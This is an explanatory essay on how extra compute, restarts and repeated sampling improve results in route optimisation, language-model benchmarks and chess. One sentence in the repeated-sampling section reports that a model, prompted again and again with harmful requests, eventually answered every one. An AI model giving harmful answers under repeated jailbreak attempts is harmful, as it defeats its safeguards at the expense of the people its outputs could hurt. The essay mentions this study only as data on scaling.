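The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* shows how much longer it can take to prove a tour optimal than to find it. Within 16 hours of receiving the data, Helsgaun found a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores that takes 35,578,434 seconds, or about 412 days. Proving it optimal took roughly another two months, and the full computation used about 43 years of processor time.

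In the first attempt at a proof, the linear program gave a bound 9,137 seconds below the tour's walking time. Splitting the problem into cases reduced the gap to 404 seconds. The team then restarted several times from stronger linear programs, and the next three attempts ended with gaps of 148, 380 and 106 seconds. The fifth attempt closed the gap after 113,651 subproblems and 23.4 years of processor time. The route stayed the same throughout, so a plot of the gap alone would show progress even though the walking time never fell.

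One split raised the bound from 4,147 seconds below the tour to 1,526 seconds below it. Before the split, the links into and out of one group of stores added up to 2.8 in the linear program's solution. A real tour crosses the boundary of a group an even number of times, so the total must be either at most 2 or at least 4. Solving these two cases separately gave bounds 1,358 and 1,526 seconds below the tour. The optimum could be in either case, so only the weaker bound holds for the whole problem.

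Each split replaces one case with two, so the number of cases can grow exponentially. The program can discard a case once its bound reaches the length of the best known tour. A good tour therefore makes the proof faster.

### Twenty-two years of records

Nobody has proved an optimum for the World tour of 1,904,711 places, and people have been improving the best known tour for more than two decades. The next table shows some of the records from the University of Waterloo's list, with each tour's excess over the current lower bound.

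| Date | Length (km) | Excess over the bound | Saved since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 7,518,425.6 | 0.083% | – |
| September 2003 | 7,517,285.6 | 0.067% | 1,140 km |
| November 2008 | 7,515,947.5 | 0.050% | 1,338 km |
| October 2011 | 7,515,778.2 | 0.047% | 169 km |
| June 2020 | 7,515,770.6 | 0.047% | 7.6 km |
| February 2021 | 7,515,756.0 | 0.047% | 14.6 km |
| October 2025 | 7,515,755.9 | 0.047% | 44 metres |

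The best tour became about 2,670 km shorter over the whole period, and nearly all of that gain came before 2012. The slowdown suggests that the tour is now very close to optimal and that most of the remaining 0.047 percent gap comes from a weak lower bound, but a long flat stretch is not conclusive. The record improved by only 7.6 km between October 2011 and June 2020, then by almost twice as much in the following eight months.

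Like the records for the tour through two million stars, these dated records do not measure how much a doubling of compute improves the solution. Another reason here is that many improvements build on earlier ones. In February 2021, Helsgaun ran LKH from a tour that Xavier Clarist had found four days earlier, and shortened it by 11.3 km. Yuichi Nagata cut the last 44 metres by adding Helsgaun's tour to a population of tours and continuing with EAX. The compute behind the 2025 record therefore includes much of the compute other people used on earlier tours.

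### Scoring a program against its own best run

The *quadratic assignment problem* shows what can go wrong when the optimum is unknown. Suppose a hospital must assign its departments to wings so that staff walk as little as possible. Each pair of departments adds to the total walking distance the number of trips between them multiplied by the distance between their wings. Moving one department changes its distance to every other.

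*Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe* (Rafiey, Xu and Karalias, 2026) presents a neural-network method for this and other problems. The network's output may not describe a valid layout, so a second procedure approximates it with a weighted mixture of a few valid layouts, and the program returns the best of them. Training does not require solved examples, so extra compute can be used to keep training the network on the instance it has to solve, which can improve the answer.

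Using the longest run as the reference can make a method like this look closer to optimal than it is. In an invented example, a program finds layouts that require 110 km of walking a day after 100 iterations, 104 km after 1,000 and 103 km after 10,000. Relative to the last result, the first two score 93.6 and 99.0 percent. But if the best possible layout requires only 90 km, the layout after 1,000 iterations requires 16 percent more walking than necessary, and the final one requires 14 percent more.

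Even a poor program's score must approach 100 percent as its number of iterations approaches that of the reference run. The figures show that the last tenfold increase in compute saved 1 km, but they don't show how much a better program could save.

The problem is milder when the reference is the best result from any program in the comparison, as it is in Fasano and colleagues' work. Adding one strong program can then lower the scores of all the others, even though their solutions haven't changed.

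### Unequal treatment and unsuitable tests

A comparison can give two solvers the same budget and still treat them unequally. Hossain and Fahim compared solvers on problems where the quantity to minimize depends on pairs of yes-or-no variables, and they let each solver evaluate 768 candidate solutions. One solver was QAOA, a quantum algorithm that draws candidates from a circuit with adjustable settings. It used 736 candidates, in 23 batches of 32, to adjust those settings, and the last 32 as its final output.

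On problems with 12 and 16 variables, QAOA did worse than random guessing when only its final 32 candidates counted, but better when all 768 counted, as they did for random guessing. The runs were identical, so the reversal came entirely from the scoring rule.

The choice of compute unit can also reverse a comparison between algorithms. On one family of problems, a version of QAOA with settings trained in advance found the optimum with a fifth to a third as many evaluations as several local search methods, but it took 54 times as many seconds as one of them.

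Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Johnson and McGeoch describe a parallel 2-opt program that used 512 processors on an instance with 11,849 cities. It took almost 200 times as long as their own 2-opt program on a single processor, and its tours were about 3 percent worse. Each of the 512 processors was slower, but most of the difference came from the method. Almost any new program would look good next to such a baseline. Johnson and McGeoch also warn that many published results for "Lin-Kernighan" come from versions that leave out key parts of the method and do worse than 3-opt. A fair comparison requires similar effort in tuning each program, using instances that are not part of the test.

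Even a fair comparison is uninformative if the instances are too easy. On 100 random cities, 100 separate Lin-Kernighan runs and 100 iterations of the iterated version both end about 0.9 percent above the bound. With 10,000 cities and 10,000 runs or iterations, the separate runs end 1.65 percent above it and the iterated version 0.89 percent. Easy instances also make it hard to measure the gain from doubling the running time, because a program that finds the optimum in the first minute can't improve in the second. Fasano and colleagues propose a plot called a *test set profile* to check whether a set of instances is informative enough to distinguish the programs being compared.

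A loose lower bound can make a good tour look poor, as with the tour through 1.33 billion stars. Researchers make the opposite error when they compare a tour with too high an estimate of the optimum. For n random points in a unit square, the optimum is close to 0.7124 × √n when n is large. Johnson and McGeoch found that many papers instead used a constant of 0.749 or 0.765, which would make a tour 5 percent too long look optimal.

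The firm can check its bound on lists short enough to solve exactly. If the shortest routes for those lists are consistently about 1 percent above the bound, a route 1.2 percent above it on a similar but longer list can probably be shortened by at most a few hundred metres per 100 km.

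## Estimating the gain from repeated attempts

The simplest way for the firm to use a second night of computing is to run its program again with a different seed and keep the shorter route. How much distance this saves depends on how much route length varies between runs. The firm can measure that variation with a few dozen runs, then estimate the shortest route it would find in a thousand runs without doing them all.

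### From the spread of single runs to the best of many

Route lengths from separate runs often follow a bell curve. The best of N runs is roughly as good as a result that one run in N reaches. On a bell curve, the chance of beating the average by x standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), so the best run beats the average by about that many standard deviations. In *Pushing the Boundary of Quantum Advantage in Hard Combinatorial Optimization*, Chowdhury, Aadit and colleagues (2025) use the same growth rate, √(ln N), for the best of N independent runs of a physics simulation.

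The formula somewhat overestimates the gain for small N, so the next table uses exact averages. The table assumes that single runs average 104 km with a standard deviation of 0.5 km.

| Runs | Best run, in standard deviations better than average | Best route | Saved by doubling the runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 104.0 km | 280 m |
| 10 | 1.5 | 103.2 km | 160 m |
| 100 | 2.5 | 102.7 km | 120 m |
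| 1,000 | 3.2 | 102.4 km | 100 m |

Some quantities have a *heavy-tailed* spread, in which extreme results are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose a company tries out product ideas, and the chance that an idea earns more than x thousand euros is 1/x^α. The best of N ideas then typically earns about N^(1/α) thousand euros, the amount that an idea has a 1/N chance of exceeding. If α = 2, doubling the number of ideas raises the typical best result by 41 percent. If α = 1, it doubles the best result, and if α = 1/2, it quadruples it. Returns to repeated attempts can therefore be linear or superlinear, but α is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on the few largest results in the sample.

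Route savings cannot have such a tail, because no route is shorter than the optimum. The bell curve also fits poorly close to the optimum. If the chance that a run ends within a gap g of the optimum is proportional to g^β, the best gap after N runs shrinks like N^(−1/β). With β = 2, each doubling of N cuts the gap by 29 percent, as on the invented curve in the section on measures of quality.

For tasks that an attempt either passes or fails, the spread reduces to one number, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. While N × p is small, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to N. If p is 1 percent, for example, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6 percent of the time. The chance rises to 63 percent with 100 attempts, 87 percent with 200 and 98 percent with 400, after which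 little is left to gain. The chance that every attempt fails keeps shrinking quickly, however, because each doubling of N squares it.

### Why restarts gain little on large instances

*Iterated Local Search* reports that local search results on large generic instances average a fixed percentage above the optimum, and that the bell curve of results narrows around this average as instances grow. Much better solutions exist, but independent runs become less and less likely to find them.

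A long tour is made up of many local stretches, and the good and bad ones largely cancel. Because the stretches are roughly independent, the spread in tour length, as a percentage of the length, shrinks like one over the square root of their number. With 100 times as many stops, it is a tenth as large. To get the same percentage gain, √(2 ln N) would have to be ten times as large, which means replacing N runs with N¹⁰⁰. Matching the gain from ten runs on the small list would take 10¹⁰⁰ runs on the large one.

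Johnson and McGeoch's results for 10,000 random cities allow a rough check. Single Lin-Kernighan runs averaged 1.96 percent above the lower bound, and the best of 10,000 runs was 1.65 percent above it. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.85 standard deviations better than average, so one standard deviation was about 0.08 percentage points. Another 10,000 runs would shorten a 100 km route by roughly 13 metres. The iterated version reached 0.89 percent after 10,000 iterations, about 13 standard deviations better than an average single run. If the bell curve held that far out, matching that result would take around 10⁴⁰ separate runs.

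The iterated version does better because it keeps the parts of a tour that are already good. If a tour has 100 regions and a single try arranges each one well with a probability of one in ten, a fresh start gets all 100 right once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. A program that reworks one region at a time and keeps each success needs about ten tries per region, or 1,000 in total. Methods that merge tours also keep what has gone well, by combining the good regions of several tours.

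Restarts can help a great deal when running time, not solution quality, varies widely between runs. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* examines a program that solves 3-SAT exactly by fixing variables one at a time and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. An unlucky early choice can trap the program in a long, useless search, so each run is stopped after as many branching steps as there are variables, and the program starts again in a new random order. On the formulas tested, the typical number of restarts was about 2^(0.0115n) for n variables. This works out to about 11 restarts for 300 variables and more than 20 billion for 3,000, so the compute needed still grows exponentially.

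### Simulated annealing and the logarithm of time

A single run can also use extra compute by searching more slowly. Simulated annealing accepts a change that lengthens the route by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At T = 1 km, it accepts 37 percent of proposed changes that add 1 km and about one in 22,000 that add 10 km.

Escaping a dead end may require a series of changes that first makes the route B km longer. This takes around e^(B/T) steps, so doubling the number of steps raises the largest B the program can overcome by only a constant amount, T × ln 2. If the remaining improvements require larger and larger values of B, the error shrinks with the logarithm of time.

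Physicists study this in spin glasses, like the one behind the seating problem. Each small magnet points up or down, and conflicting forces act between pairs. David Huse and Daniel Fisher argued in *Residual energies after slow cooling of disordered systems* (1986) that the energy left above the minimum after a long cooling time τ generally falls like 1/(ln τ)^ζ, for a fixed exponent ζ. Santoro, Martoňák and colleagues, in *Theory of Quantum Annealing of an Ising Spin Glass*, give the prediction as ζ ≤ 2 and work out an example with ζ = 2. With that exponent, reducing the leftover energy of a million-step run tenfold takes about 10¹³ times as many steps. Doubling the length of a million-step run reduces the leftover energy by 9 percent, and doubling a run of 10¹² steps reduces it by 5 percent.

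Errors in early simulations followed power laws, which seemed to contradict the prediction. Santoro and colleagues annealed a grid of 80 by 80 magnets 45 times and compared the average result with the exact minimum. On a log-log plot, the curve gradually flattened as the runs got longer, whereas a pure power law would give a straight line. The data were compatible with the logarithmic law but were not sufficient to determine its exponent. For a related magnet model, *Optimization in random field Ising models by quantum annealing* reports logarithmic decay with exponents of 2 to 3 in one and two dimensions, and slower decay in three dimensions that agrees with a predicted exponent of 1. With that exponent, reducing the error left after a million steps by a factor of ten would take 10⁵⁴ times as many steps.

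A problem on which annealing improves slowly may still be easy for another method. *Cooling-rate dependence for the spin-glass ground-state energy* (1986) found power laws for two simpler models and logarithmic decay for three NP-complete ones, and speculated that the logarithmic decay was related to NP-completeness. Huse and Fisher rejected a similar conjecture. The 80 by 80 grid supports their view, because an exact algorithm finds its minimum in polynomial time even though annealing approaches it extremely slowly.

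### One fast machine or many slow ones

Given enough memory, doubling a machine's speed is at least as good as doubling the number of machines, and often better. The faster machine can do the work of two ordinary ones by alternating between their tasks, but two ordinary machines cannot always match it, because some steps need the result of the step before.

Independent restarts and pass-or-fail attempts divide perfectly among machines. Proofs of optimality also divide well, because a program can bound separate cases on separate processors. A single annealing run does not divide in this way, because each change starts from the route the previous one left. A chess engine's search divides only partly among threads.

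Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup from running a job on several processors when only part of the work can be divided. If a fraction s of the work must run in sequence, P processors speed up the job by a factor of 1/(s + (1−s)/P). Suppose a planning job takes ten hours on one processor, and one hour of that work cannot be divided. Nine processors finish the job in two hours and 18 finish it in an hour and a half, but adding more can never bring the time below one hour. Doubling the speed of the nine processors, rather than their number, cuts the time from two hours to one.

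Whether to use one long run or many short ones depends on how much the results vary between runs. If the error falls like 1/(ln τ)², a run of 100 million steps ends with 44 percent less error than a run of one million. A hundred separate runs of a million steps use the same compute, and their best result is 2.5 standard deviations better than average. On a large instance, where the standard deviation might be 2 percent of the average error, the best result improves on the average by 5 percent. On a small instance with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the improvement is 50 percent, so the separate runs do better.

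Parallel copies can achieve more if they exchange information. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on spin glasses with 2,687 magnets, using a method that links copies of the problem and gradually strengthens the links until the copies agree. With 2,850 linked copies, the error fell by about 43 percent with each doubling of the annealing time. Fifty independent runs of 32 copies each improved at a similar rate but levelled off sooner.

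An alternative method, *parallel tempering*, runs copies at different temperatures and lets neighbouring copies swap states. The hot copies explore widely, while the cold ones preserve good solutions. With 132 copies, its error at first fell by 31 percent per doubling, compared with 36 percent for the linked copies. But its error was lower for the same compute, and it kept improving after the linked copies had levelled off. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that ranking methods by the exponent alone can be misleading.

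Language models offer the same choice, since a model can reason for longer before answering or produce many separate answers. Both options use chips that could otherwise run other tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a company using 100 times as much compute on each task can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once.

### Repeated sampling from language models

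*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone could improve models' results. Each model attempted every problem many times, and a problem counted as covered if at least one attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and covered 56 percent with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points per doubling of attempts. The best system available at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt.

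The average success rate of one attempt is a poor predictor of the gain from repeated attempts. In the same experiments, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem. If every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts per problem would have solved 86 percent of them. They solved only 7.1 percent, because the successes came from a minority of the problems.

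Differences in difficulty also change the shape of the curve. The chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially on any one problem, but Brown and colleagues often found something close to a power law over a whole set of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how exponential decay on each problem can produce a power law over the set. Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. After N attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/N, while those with p well below 1/N almost certainly remain unsolved. The overall failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/N. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the failure rate falls like N^(−b).

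For example, if p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average failure rate is 1/(N+1), so it is 10 percent after nine attempts and 5 percent after 19. With b = 1/2, each doubling of N removes only 29 percent of the failures. Data from 128 mathematics problems fit this account: the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests, one model answered every request within the allowed number of attempts. Its average failure rate fell faster than a power law, which also fits the account because there was no tail of very hard requests.

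To forecast the gain from more attempts, it therefore helps to estimate how p varies between problems instead of extending the average curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, the 2025 paper's version of this method had about a tenth of the error of an ordinary curve fit. Ignoring the variation can overstate the gain. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a Llama 3 model solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, coverage would reach 96 percent after ten attempts. The measured rates gave 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less if it fails on the same problems, and the solve rates of the Llama 3 model and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80.

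Training also changes how much repeated attempts help. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which training leaves fewer very hard cases, so further attempts succeed sooner. But *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise the success rate of single attempts while lowering coverage after 256 attempts. Suppose training changes a model's success rate from 20 to 60 percent on one problem and from 2 to 0 percent on another. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 30 percent, but its coverage after 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

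### The need for a reliable checker

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a Llama model's coverage of mathematics problems rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. When a majority vote or a model trained to score answers chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

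Iyengar derives a formula for the case where a checker accepts or rejects each answer and the program submits a random accepted one. In an invented example, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so making more attempts cannot raise the chance of submitting a correct answer above two-thirds.

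| Attempts | At least one correct answer | Correct answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 66.5% |

Asking more checkers may not help, because they make the same mistakes. In one of Iyengar's tests, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured the effect of doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 on a hard set of geometry problems. Coverage rose from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but the share of correct answers after selection rose only from 37.9 to 38.0 percent.

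Coverage can rise without any reasoning. If the answers to a test are all whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program that lists those numbers reaches full coverage in 100 attempts. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) conjecture that part of the gain in published results comes from guessing common answers, and they propose comparing models with a baseline that lists such answers.

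### Open mathematics problems at two budgets

Formal proofs avoid both difficulties, because a program can check them reliably and a lucky guess does not pass. On 1 September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Astra resolved five across all their attempts with it, including less systematic ones. Those attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

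Eleven times the money gave 2.5 times the solutions, or about 30 percent more per doubling of spending. These figures can't reliably be treated as two points on a curve, because the extra attempts varied in their budgets, the setup of the agent and the number of tries per conjecture. Some of the money also went on conjectures Astra had already resolved. It disproved one of them in all six attempts and proved another in all four, and these repeats added to the cost but not to the number of solutions.

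The smaller budget let attempts spend more than $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the program metered spending at another model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by leaving out a third solution that had cost $405. The same run therefore gives two solutions with a limit of $300 and three with a limit of about $550. At the true prices, the whole run would have cost around $37,000, so the $20,000 seems to be the cost of a run that really stopped at $300 per conjecture. The correction cannot undo any effect of the wrong budget display, which still showed about $140 remaining when Astra had spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

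With so few solutions, chance matters too. Astra resolved two of the five conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If its true success rate on such a conjecture is one in three, all three attempts would fail 30 percent of the time. Most of the others look much harder. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unresolved conjectures without a single success. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been 97 percent. By 29 October, however, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

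Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how much larger budgets and additional attempts each contribute. Each has its own scaling curve, and the existing runs don't separate them. Every solution to three of the five conjectures cost more than $300, so Astra might not have solved any of them no matter how many $300 attempts it made.

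## Measuring the gain in games and prediction

A delivery firm can compare the length of its route with a lower bound on the shortest possible length. Nobody can compute the best move in most chess positions, so researchers measure a chess program by its results against opponents. The measured gain from doubling compute in a game therefore depends partly on the opponents and on how the rating scale treats draws. Forecasters similarly have no reference in advance and can check a temperature prediction only against the weather that follows.

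### Looking further ahead

A chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on. It can rarely follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates who is winning, for example from the pieces left on the board. It then works backwards through this *game tree*, assuming that each side picks its best move.

Each move by one player is a *ply*. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six plies means a million. Every extra ply multiplies the work by ten, so doubling the compute adds only about 0.3 plies.

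Good programs skip most of the tree. If one reply to a move wins the program's queen, the program can reject the move without checking whether another reply is even worse. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish chess project, lists how many positions each version searches from the start of a game. Stockfish 17 searches about 631,000 positions to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30. On average, each extra ply multiplies the work by 1.26, so doubling the compute adds three plies. For Stockfish 9, the factor is 1.41 and a doubling adds two. The work grows exponentially with depth in both versions, though their depths are not strictly comparable because the newer version skips more lines of play.

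### From ratings to odds

Chess players use *Elo* ratings to predict results, because the number of extra games a program will win can't be predicted from search depth alone. The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of d points gives odds of 10^(d/400) to one, where the odds are the higher-rated player's expected score divided by the other's. A lead of 100 points therefore gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, or ten-to-one odds.

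The next table shows how a program would perform against a copy of itself with less compute if each doubling of compute added 73 Elo points.

| Compute, relative to the opponent | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 73 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 times | 146 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 8 times | 219 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 32 times | 365 | 8.2 | 89% |
| 1,024 times | 730 | 67 | 98.5% |

Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 1.52, so the odds follow a power law, growing roughly as compute^0.6. Elo, measured from the same results, grows with the logarithm of compute. For any other constant Elo gain per doubling, the exponent is that gain divided by 120.

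People disagree about which scale better describes progress in chess. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues that Elo is the natural measure of skill, partly because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide. On that scale, exponential improvements in hardware and algorithms have produced only linear gains in play. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the chess program Komodo, objects in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025) that every 400 points represent a tenfold ratio of scores, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in results.

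The Princeton post acknowledges that the two scales lead to identical predictions, so no chess result could settle the dispute. Neither scale suits a player paid by the point, because the expected score cannot exceed 100 percent. In the example, the first doubling adds 10 percentage points to the score and the tenth adds less than one. Over a long match, though, a small edge per game can become a near-certain win.

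### Historical records in five fields

Thompson and colleagues used records of past systems to estimate how much performance improves with computing power. For chess, they matched the ratings of programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each could evaluate per second. For Go, they used records since 1990, because few earlier ones mention computing power. For weather, they compared errors in temperature forecasts with the capacity of the US weather agency's computers. For oil exploration, they used BP's success rate in offshore wells, excluding three other companies because their data were too sparse or unreliable. For protein folding, they reviewed around 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five systems.

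| Field | Records | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 73 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 74 Elo | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 0.10 °F | 94% |
| Protein structure (score out of 100) | 5 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 87% |
| Oil wells (BP's success rate) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% |

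The chess figure is close to an estimate by the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When planning the hardware, the team expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points.

If returns in these fields are logarithmic, as Thompson and colleagues conclude, each further 100 Elo points in chess takes 2.6 times as much compute. Such a pattern is plausible given how weather programs work. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how the air in each box affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of every box takes eight times the compute, so doubling the compute shortens each side by only 21 percent.

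### Compute and algorithms that improved together

Programmers also improved their algorithms over these decades, so some of the gains that the regression attributes to computing power may have come from better methods. Computing power "explains" 94 percent of the variation in forecast errors only in the sense that the data lie close to a line. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so anything else that improved steadily over the same years, such as satellite observations, could fit the errors about as well.

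The oil estimate shows how fragile such regressions can be. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which should have raised the success rate by about 228 percentage points, at 43 points per tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that, for a fixed amount of compute, success fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out, or 294 points over the same period. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so neither figure can be true across the whole period. The regression splits a modest change into two large trends that nearly cancel.

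One way to remove shared trends is to compare the change in performance from one record to the next with the change in compute. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the estimate for chess fell from 242 to 93 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Its standard error was 55, so the data are nearly compatible with no effect, and compute explained only 3 percent of the variation. The estimate for three-day forecasts fell from 0.33 to 0.21 degrees. The Go estimate held up better, at 209 points. Comparing changes is a strict test because programmers may take years to make full use of new hardware, and errors in individual records have more influence on the result.

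Thompson and colleagues base their claim of causation mainly on engineering experience. The weather agency, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. They also argue that organizations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not improve results. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't confirm the size of the effect in the table.

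For proteins, a more direct test shows a much smaller effect. Thompson and colleagues analysed data from Rosetta@home, which spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of computers, comparing results from the same method with different amounts of computing. For proteins with no similar known structure to guide the prediction, ten times the compute added 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 6.7 points in the historical data for the same type of problem. The paper's text gives the gain as 3 percent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, but even 3 points would be less than half the historical estimate. Two of the five historical systems were versions of AlphaFold, a learned model that differed from older programs in much more than the amount of compute it used.

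### Tests that change only the thinking time

Chess allows much cleaner tests, because a program can play against a copy of itself that has more time. *Useful data* reports a match of 1,000 games in which one copy of Stockfish had 60 seconds per game, plus a little extra for each move, and the other had eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. This is a lead of 218 Elo points (±16), or about 73 points per doubling of time.

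The exact agreement with the historical estimate is partly luck, because the gain depends on how much time the program already has. At 10 seconds per game, eight threads beat one thread by 327 points, and one thread with eight times the time beat those eight threads by 66. Adding the two leads suggests a gain of about 393 points from eight times the time, or 131 per doubling. (All of these results come from older versions of Stockfish.)

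Adding threads helps less than adding time. In the 60-second games, eight threads gained 179 points, or 82 percent of the gain from eight times the thinking time. At 73 points per doubling of time, that matches the gain from only about 5.5 times the thinking time. In later tests, the loss from dividing the search grew with the number of threads but shrank in longer games. With 64 threads and a budget equivalent to about four minutes per game, Stockfish had to search about twice as many positions in total to play as well as it did with one thread.

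In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) tested a single version, Stockfish 8, over a much wider range of thinking times. Hippke started with 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved the thinking time, playing each copy against one with half its time.

| Positions per move | Elo gained by the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 8,500 | 335 |
| 17,100 | 201 |
| 34,100 | 277 |
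| 68,300 | 86 |
| 136,500 | 175 |
| 273,000 | 53 |
| 546,000 | 67 |
| 1.1 million | 108 |
| 2.2 million | 35 |
| 4.4 million | 28 |
| 8.7 million | 20 |
| 17.5 million | 14 |

The overall decline is clear, but the individual figures are noisy. Hippke played only 100 games for the comparison at the highest level. If half were draws, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 25 points, so the true gain could be zero or several times the measured 14. The Stockfish project advises that accurate comparisons at this level typically need tens of thousands of games.

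No single figure applies to every program either. In *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek reports tests of five versions of Stockfish, each searching a fixed number of positions per move. The largest gain from doubling that number was 100 Elo points for Stockfish 1.31 and 319 for Stockfish 16, which made its largest gain when searching very few positions. Kominek describes the overall curve as a distorted S. Strictly logarithmic returns would appear as a straight line in Elo, which can fit the steep middle of such a curve but not its upper end.

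### How draws compress the scale

Part of the flattening comes from the rating scale. A chess game is usually a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. When both programs rarely make one, the stronger program has few chances to win, so its expected score stays close to 50 percent even if it almost never loses.

In the Stockfish match with eight times the thinking time, the copy with more time won 112 games for each one it lost. If we discard the draws, its lead is about 820 Elo points instead of 218. The chess page *time odds matches* shows the same effect when thinking time doubles from one second per move to two. Dragon 2.0, a version of Komodo, gained 68 points and drew 73 percent of its games. The stronger Stockfish 14 gained only 38 points and drew 84 percent. But their ratios of wins to losses differed much less, at about 6.6 and 5.2. *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing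 returns* reports a tiny test in which Stockfish 14 drew all 12 games against a copy with 12 times the thinking time.

Testers can reduce draws by starting from unbalanced positions, in which one side is close to winning. The programs play each position twice, swapping sides. With 60 seconds each, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 Elo points from balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones.

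The Stockfish project therefore also uses a measure based on pairs of games from the same opening. It takes the ratio of pairs a program won to pairs it lost, counting a pair double if one program won both games and ignoring tied pairs. A score of 100 points means a ratio of ten to one. The project gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times the thinking time of Stockfish 17 and recorded how far it caught up. Eight times the thinking time is three doublings, so dividing the improvement by three gives the average gain per doubling.

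| Openings | Starting time per game | Elo points per doubling | Game-pair points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 41 | 64 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 21 | 52 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 61 | 67 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 39 | 57 |

With balanced openings, the Elo gain from a doubling falls by almost half when the games start from 60 seconds instead of 10, while the game-pair gain falls by only about a fifth. Returns diminish on both measures, but the Elo scale makes the decline look much steeper. Some of the decline in Hippke's figures probably has the same cause, but we can't tell how much without the draw rates.

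The scale also has a ceiling, because no program can do better than perfect play. The Princeton post estimates how far below it a program might be. Suppose a program chooses a wrong move 1 percent of the time and a game lasts 50 moves per side, so that it plays about half of its games without a mistake. Even if a perfect opponent wins all the rest, the program scores at least 25 percent, so it is at most about 200 Elo points below perfect play. Like a lower bound on a route's length, this limits how much any amount of extra compute could improve the result.

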